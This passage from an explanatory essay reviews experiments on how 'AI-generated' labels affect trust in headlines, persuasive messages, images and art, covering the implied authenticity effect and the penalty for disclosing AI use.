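People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories. The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which almost cancelled that advantage.

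A second experiment, on about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers thought the label meant. Some participants received no explanation. Altay and Gilardi gave the others one of three definitions:

| What participants learned about "AI-generated" | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowered them by 0.10 points |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
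| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Lowered them by 0.08 points |

People who received no explanation of the label reacted almost exactly like those who were told that AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked them directly what the label meant, they agreed most with the interpretation that AI had written the whole article.

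If a website labelled the Porto nurse's translated article about ambulances "AI-generated", many readers would probably assume that a model had written it by itself. The experiment did not include a translation, but the results suggest that one sentence explaining what she did could remove most of the penalty. Altay and Gilardi also describe an American study by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see the list of sources that the AI had used.

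Platforms would struggle to copy these explanations. Altay and Gilardi made participants answer a question about the definition and then repeated the definition. Meta's users rarely clicked on its "AI info" labels, so an explanation that appears only after a click would reach very few people.

### Labels on persuasive messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a label makes an argument less persuasive, which is a different question from whether it makes readers doubt a headline. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

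The messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about 2 points either way. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed that AI was the author, so participants had not simply ignored it.

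The wording may explain part of the contrast with the headline experiments. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description that no platform uses, and it could have offset some of the distrust that "AI-generated" causes. The material also differed, since an argument for paying athletes includes reasons that readers can weigh regardless of who wrote it, while a headline gives no reasons and leaves them little to judge it by except its source. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages and chose policies on which few people had firm views, so their result may not apply to a false message about abortion or immigration.

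The results suggest that a label would do little against a campaign that uses AI to produce sound but one-sided arguments. The data come from 2024, and public opinion of AI may have changed since then.

The Debrief describes a later experiment in which more than 400 people read science posts on social media. An AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. If other researchers can repeat that result, such a label would be worse than one that has no effect. But this is one fairly small study, and it conflicts with larger ones in which labels either lowered belief in false content or left it unchanged.

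### The implied authenticity effect

Labelling some content may also lead people to trust unlabelled content more, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Researchers first found something similar with fact-checks. When a platform marked some false stories as false, people became more likely to believe the false stories it had not marked. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz warned in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* that AI labels might have a similar "implied un-manipulated effect". The risk is serious because platforms left most of the deepfakes in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues unlabelled.

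In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, unlabelled headlines received about the same ratings whether or not other headlines had labels. This was true even in the second experiment, where they told participants that every AI-generated headline would be labelled, which should have encouraged people to trust the rest.

The best evidence for the effect concerns images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU in April 2025. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, each of which paired a claim with a picture. Half of the claims were true and half of the pictures were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and in the last group a third of the pictures had the wrong status. The comparison between people who saw labels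 and people who saw none came out as follows:

| Picture | Claim | What changed when people saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected the claim |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | More people wrongly believed the claim |
| Human-made | True | No clear difference |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true. The label helped only slightly with false claims. Participants rejected 84.9% of them when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

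To see whether the labels helped overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure called sensitivity, written d′. It depends on two rates. H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and F is the share of false claims that the person accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A person who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A participant of average caution would accept about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels that lawmakers hope will protect people from misinformation made participants slightly worse at recognising it.

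The rise in belief in false claims beside human-made pictures differs somewhat from the effect that critics of labelling had feared. People who took the missing label as a sign that a picture was authentic were right, but they wrongly concluded that the caption was true as well. A genuine photograph of one riot, for example, can illustrate a false story about another.

Critics worry most about fake pictures that escape labelling. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people judged false claims with AI pictures less accurately when some of those pictures lacked labels than when all of them had one. That could be just because the unlabelled fakes came without a warning. To show that the labels on other pictures made these fakes more convincing, the researchers would need to compare them with the same fakes in a feed without labels.

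The side effect could still outweigh the benefit, depending on which false posts people see. Suppose a reader sees 100 false posts with AI pictures and 900 with real photographs used out of context. If labels stop her from believing 3 of the posts with AI pictures but lead her to believe 1 more in every 100 of those with real photographs, she avoids 3 mistakes and makes 9 new ones.

The survey's artificial setup may have exaggerated how much people rely on labels. Participants were told to look for false claims and had little to go on except a caption and a picture, with the author's name blurred. Real users can check who posted something, though many will not bother.

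### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Labels can also change how much people value a work, even when the work makes no claim that could be false. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw the same paintings with different labels. People who believed AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful, less profound and less valuable. The AI label also reduced awe, especially among people who thought only humans can be creative. In another experiment, people rated an image before they knew who had made it, and their opinion of it fell when they learned AI had made it.

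In an experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 466 people rated ten poems. Those who believed that named poets had written them all rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who believed that an AI program had. Part of that difference may come from the poets' fame, because only the human label included names, such as Shakespeare.

This penalty may not be a mistake. People who like a painting less after learning that a model made it may be judging its colours unfairly, or they may care about the effort and experience behind a work as well as its looks. Fisher relied on the second idea when she argued that readers of *Emma* admire Jane Austen's mind. Ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations, because either would lower the score.

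Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Rae in which readers felt more negative towards a creator, and were less satisfied with the content, when they believed AI was involved. The readers' profession can also matter. Altay and Gilardi describe a Dutch experiment in which journalists preferred news articles labelled as human-written, while members of the public tended to prefer the same articles labelled as computer-written.

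The penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Germani and Spitale cite research suggesting that many artists and writers do so because disclosure makes the work seem less authentic and less valuable. A rule that relies on declarations therefore puts honest people at a disadvantage that dishonest people can avoid. Honest people can also be penalized on suspicion alone, like the applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues.

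There is some evidence that readers of different ages react differently to the labels. Gallegos and colleagues found that older people were about 3 points less persuaded by a message labelled AI-written than by one labelled human-written. They found no such difference by political party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI. Wittenberg and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences by age and digital literacy.

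These experiments could not test whether disclosure penalizes women more than men. Altay and Gilardi's headlines had no source, Gallegos and colleagues removed the author's identity, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues blurred the names and profile pictures. This was a sensible way to isolate the label's effect. But in an office or on an artist's own page, people know whose work they are judging, and any prejudice against that person could add to the penalty.

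### Crediting favourite pictures to people

Most art on the internet carries no reliable label, so viewers have to guess who made it. Chen and colleagues used a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. More than 11,000 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated, and then named their favourite. The median participant identified 60% of the pictures correctly.

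People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. But some people call most pictures human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so Chen and colleagues fitted this model to the judgments of the 9,152 people who had both named and judged a favourite:

judged human = β × favourite + person + picture + error

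"Judged human" is 1 if the person thought a human made the picture and 0 otherwise, and "favourite" is 1 only for the picture the person liked best. The "person" term adjusts for each participant's general tendency to answer "human", and the "picture" term adjusts for how human-made each picture looks to participants overall. After these adjustments, participants were 22.1 percentage points (β) more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This effect was almost the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites, and it was positive for all 50 pictures.

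Some people who disliked AI art still mistook it for human work. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a human had made it. So more than a third of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art preferred an AI picture that they thought was human-made.

These results could mean that people enjoy a picture more when they already think a human made it, or that they treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. The first explanation is possible because the participants chose their favourite after judging all the pictures. In Porter and Machery's experiment, 230 other people rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for each extra point they gave on the seven-point scale. Yet they rated the AI poems higher on average, so a poem's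 quality was, if anything, a sign of AI authorship. Collecting the ratings first does not rule out the first explanation, since readers may suspect who the author is before they rate a poem.

The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test, and its organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects. The exact figure would probably differ for ordinary people scrolling through ordinary pictures. Still, the result shows that sellers whose AI pictures are widely liked gain most from leaving them unlabelled. They will often receive credit for human work without claiming it, and a label would take that credit away. Chen and colleagues had no data on purchases, so they could not estimate the credit's monetary value.

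### Synthetic and false

Germani and Spitale argue that AI labels lead people to confuse "synthetic" with "false", although content is disinformation only if it is intended to deceive. They worry that teachers, artists and health workers will avoid useful tools because a label would make accurate work look suspect. They would rather teach people to check evidence and recognise manipulation, since those skills work on any message.

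The experiments support much of this argument. AI labels lowered belief in true headlines and in true claims beside AI pictures. However, readers only partly confuse "AI-generated" with "false", since a "False" label had about three times the effect of an AI label on the headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues made half of the claims false for both kinds of picture, so the label in their survey contained no information about truth, and readers who relied on it were bound to make mistakes. But on a real platform, readers would be right to trust labelled news posts less if most posts with AI pictures were false and most others were true. This would still be unfair to accurate posts with labels, and relying on the label would stop working as more honest publishers used AI pictures.

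Many people want to know a work's origin for reasons unrelated to truth. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held online discussions with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Some wanted labels to tell artists' "genuine work" from AI work, or because generated pictures create unrealistic expectations. Others preferred to support human artists or had no interest in AI content. In the survey, 75.7% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. But two-thirds of those who saw only correct labels believed they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, although there were none.

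Germani and Spitale reply that the public wants to know how AI was involved, which their proposed written statement would explain. Their examples of what people want to know are whether a quotation is real, whether somebody verified a claim, and whether experts reviewed the work. All three concern reliability, so a buyer who wants to pay a human illustrator would not learn from them whether a human made the picture. A written statement could include that information, but only if its author accepts that origin matters for its own sake.

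People also disagree about which uses of AI they want to be told about. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should signal changes that matter to audiences rather than technical ones. In the discussions, a few people thought background improvements and filters needed no label, while others wanted one for every AI edit because even a subtle change might alter the meaning. One participant did not care about pictures of dogs, pies or cars but wanted labels on politicians and global events. Most of the group eventually preferred to label everything because they could not agree on which uses to leave unlabeled.
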